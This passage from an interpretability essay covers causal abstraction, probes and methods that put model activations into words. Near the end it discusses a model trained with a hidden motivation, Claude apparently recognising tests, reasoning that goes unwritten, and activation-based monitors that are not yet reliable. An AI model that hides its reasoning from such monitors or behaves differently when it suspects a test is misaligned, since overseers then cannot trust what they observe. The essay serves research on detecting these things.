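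- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- For every possible output, each layer has some state that would produce it.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to accommodate the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Most of these are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, almost certainly satisfy the second before training, if their numbers have unlimited precision. The third can fail in theory for models with large vocabularies, but seems to hold in practice.

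The theorem holds because, when every internal state identifies the input that produced it, a translation can in effect look up the input, work out the value of any variable in the algorithm, and choose a state that leads to the required output. Chalmers's machine with a recorder of past inputs worked in much the same way. Geiger and colleagues therefore treat the theorem as a stronger version of the triviality arguments of Putnam and Searle. By Aaronson's test, the translation would do most of the computing.

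Sutter and colleagues also tried to find such translations in practice. They measured how often, after a swap, the network gave the output that the algorithm predicted. In a small network trained on the same-or-different task, rotations worked well in the early layers but much less well in the third. With a reversible neural network as the translation, the match was nearly perfect in all three layers, so how hard the variables seemed to find in the third layer depended on the choice of translation. With the most powerful translation, even a network with random weights, which had learned nothing, gave the predicted output more than 80% of the time.

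They repeated this with language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences. In one, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm stores the order of the names in a variable and uses it to choose between them. Only the two larger models had learned the task. But the researchers found translations that matched the algorithm to models of every size, and the match was perfect for models with random weights.

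An untrained model can't have a method for working out who received the mango, so the translation itself must have learned the task. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the network solves the task. The experiments also failed for one proposed algorithm for the same-or-different task, which stores the first input and does everything else in a single step. The theorem implies that a translation exists for this algorithm, but the researchers' translations were right only about half the time. They suspect that their translating network was too small. Geiger and colleagues emphasise how hard such translations can be to find, which may somewhat reassure a researcher who worries about finding one by accident.

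One response is to allow only rotations and similar linear translations. In the largest language model, the match under a linear translation improved as the model learned the task, whereas the match under the most powerful translation was nearly perfect throughout training. Sutter and colleagues find this response appealing but say they can't justify it formally. Linear translations sometimes did better than the model itself, so they may also have learned some of the task. Other researchers have found small networks that store information in ways no linear translation can extract, so a rule allowing only linear translations would miss it.

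### Predicting what happens next

Geiger and colleagues accept that, on their definition, such a network implements every algorithm for its task. They point out that a researcher who knows the translation has real control over the network and can change any variable in the algorithm to get the predicted output. But they deny that every implementation is a good explanation. People usually want an explanation to help them predict what a system will do in new cases.

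Suppose a child succeeds at the same-or-different task with shapes and faces, and we explain this by saying that she compares each pair and then compares the results. If she can tell up from down, she should also succeed with pairs of arrows. If she fails with the arrows, we would conclude that she had learned something narrower. An explanation that only matched her answers about shapes and faces wouldn't predict either outcome.

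Sutter and colleagues' translations fail this kind of test. When the researchers fitted a translation to sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, the match was poor. A near-perfect match on the familiar names was almost certain whether or not the model used the algorithm, so it was hardly evidence that it did. A match on new names would have been much stronger evidence, because a translation that had only memorised the old names would have been unlikely to produce it.

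In a 2025 study that Geiger and colleagues describe, Jing Huang and others used only linear translations to locate variables in language models. They then used the variables to predict how the models would behave on variations of a task. For example, a model that had to decide whether a price fell between two numbers might be given prices in Turkish lira or Canadian dollars. The variables helped to predict the model's behaviour on variations where other methods of prediction could fail. Roughly, the model was right when it had fitted the new input into its existing algorithm. This is good evidence that the variables were part of how the models worked, though it doesn't show that a more complicated translation could never pass the same test.

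There are similar signs elsewhere. Anthropic's researchers found that the feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active in lists of references, where the model had not been asked to add but could predict the year a journal volume was published by adding the volume number to the year the journal began. Nanda's small network first memorised the sums it had seen, then gradually replaced the memorised sums with its dials. Geiger and colleagues take this as suggestive evidence that networks begin to handle new cases when they acquire an algorithm.

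If a good explanation is one that predicts new cases, the observer doesn't need an answer key to test it. They compare the model's output with what the proposed algorithm would give, and both may be wrong. If Claude adds by combining a rough size with a last digit, it should sometimes be off by ten, so an answer of 105 for 36+59 would fit this explanation better than 96 would. The observer does need to be able to run the algorithm, but a computer can help.

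They also have to decide which inputs are new cases of the same task. If the task is only to compare numbers, the currency seems irrelevant, and a model that succeeds in dollars ought to succeed in lira. But suppose the model is asked whether a price of 100 lira falls between limits of 50 and 150 dollars. The answer is yes if the task is to compare the bare numbers and no if it is to compare the sums of money. Nothing inside the model determines which comparison people want. Geiger and colleagues say that people often describe tasks only vaguely, and that what makes an explanation good depends partly on the interests and background knowledge of the people it is for.

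So the observer still needs to know the task, but uses that knowledge to choose an algorithm and a range of inputs rather than to mark each answer. This is still progress, because once the observer has made those choices, the prediction's success depends on the model. Sutter and colleagues, for instance, chose to test their translation on new names, but they could not decide how the test turned out.

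### Probes that learn the task themselves

Researchers sometimes have no complete algorithm in mind and just want to know whether a model has worked out some fact, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. To find out, they often train a probe, a small model that reads such information from a network's activations. The reporter in the diamond and vault example is an ambitious kind of probe.

Suppose a probe correctly labels the part of speech of 97% of words. The network may have worked out the parts of speech and stored them where the probe could read them. Or the activations may only identify each word, and the probe may have learned from its own training examples that "table" is usually a noun. In that case, the knowledge of grammar is in the probe and the labels people gave it.

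In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks to help separate these possibilities. They gave each word a fixed random label, so "table" might always have label 7 and "run" always label 3. The network could not have learned these labels, so a probe that gets them right must have memorised them. Suppose a simple probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 70% on random labels, while a more powerful one scores 97% and 93%. The simple probe's success on parts of speech is better evidence about the network, because that probe is much worse at memorising. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between the two scores selectivity.

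Other researchers proposed weighing a probe's accuracy against its complexity, or measuring how much information is needed to describe what it had learned. Sutter and colleagues say this debate was never resolved, and that causal abstraction has brought it back, this time about the translation instead of the probe.

Even a selective probe shows only that information is present. A network may carry information that it never uses. In the simulated game console chip, for example, some activity followed the brightness of the screen without controlling it. Geiger and colleagues therefore say that an internal state represents something only if the system also uses the information for the task and the state could misrepresent it. In the same-or-different network, overwriting the two units for the first pair makes them wrongly indicate a mismatch, and the output changes accordingly.

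### Putting activations into words

Some newer tools use a language model to describe another model's activations in ordinary sentences. These descriptions are much easier to read than a list of numbers, but they may draw on information the describing model already contains. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether two such methods reveal anything about the model being described that the describing model could not have produced without access to the activations.

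Many earlier tests asked about general facts. For example, the target reads a text that mentions the United States, and the describer has to use the target's activations to name the country's currency. Li and colleagues gave the same questions to a model that saw the original text but no activations. With one family of models, the text-only model was right 64% of the time on average, the same as the better of the two methods. With another family, it scored 68%, against 61% for the better method. A correct answer such as "dollar" therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1, because the describer would probably have given it whether or not it could read the target's knowledge.

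The researchers then trained target models on biographies of fictional people, so that the targets learned facts that the describers had not. In one version the names, countries, foods and other details were all invented, and both methods scored zero. Another version used real countries and foods but shuffled them, so that a person's name no longer suggested where they came from. The describer's answers fitted the original details better than the shuffled ones the target had learned, so it seems to have been guessing from the names.

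In the most telling experiment, Li and colleagues did the reverse and taught the invented facts to the describer but not to the target. A describer that reported only what the target knew should have scored zero. The two methods scored between 12% and 50%, depending on the question, close to the 15% to 47% they scored when both models knew the facts. Lucky guesses may account for some of this, since each question had at most ten possible answers and one method got several attempts. But the answers can't have come from the target, whether the describer remembered or guessed them.

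These results concern two methods and fairly small models, and Li and colleagues still consider the approach promising. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* introduced a method with a built-in check. One model describes an activation in text, and a second model reconstructs the activation from that text alone. Both are trained to make the reconstruction close to the original. Nobody has to know what the activation means, and a guess that contains no information about the activation won't help to reconstruct it.

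But a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, acknowledge that the training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to interpret. A false sentence can help reconstruction as much as a true one if the second model has learned to use it. In one case the describer wrongly reported that a text contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". People can catch that sort of error by reading the text, but they can't check a claim about the model's private reasoning this way.

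Both the describer and the reconstructing model begin as copies of the target, which changes the worry that Li and colleagues raised. A copy is unlikely to supply facts that the target lacks, but its description might reflect its own interpretation of a text rather than the target's interpretation at that moment. Anthropic's descriptions suggested that Claude recognised a test on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, against less than 1% of ordinary conversations. We would expect this if Claude often suspects that it is being tested. But the figures could look much the same if the describer recovered enough of the problem from the activations to recognise the test on its own. Anthropic advises looking for themes that recur across many descriptions and confirming them by other methods.

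Better evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers knew the answer because they had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motivation. It led to dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. An automated auditor had to discover the motivation without seeing the training data behind it. It succeeded between 12% and 15% of the time with the descriptions, and less than 3% of the time without them, even when it had other tools for looking inside the model. The descriptions therefore seem to have revealed something that was hard to find otherwise, although the auditor still failed in most attempts.

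Anthropic has nevertheless come to depend more on such tools. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team is focusing less on fully explaining how networks work and more on research that could soon improve safety. One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become less useful. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Lindsey reports that turning activations into text is proving practical and that Anthropic already runs monitors based on it, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. This caution seems right, because researchers have confirmed descriptions when they had planted the answer themselves or could check the text, but a monitor is most valuable when they can do neither.
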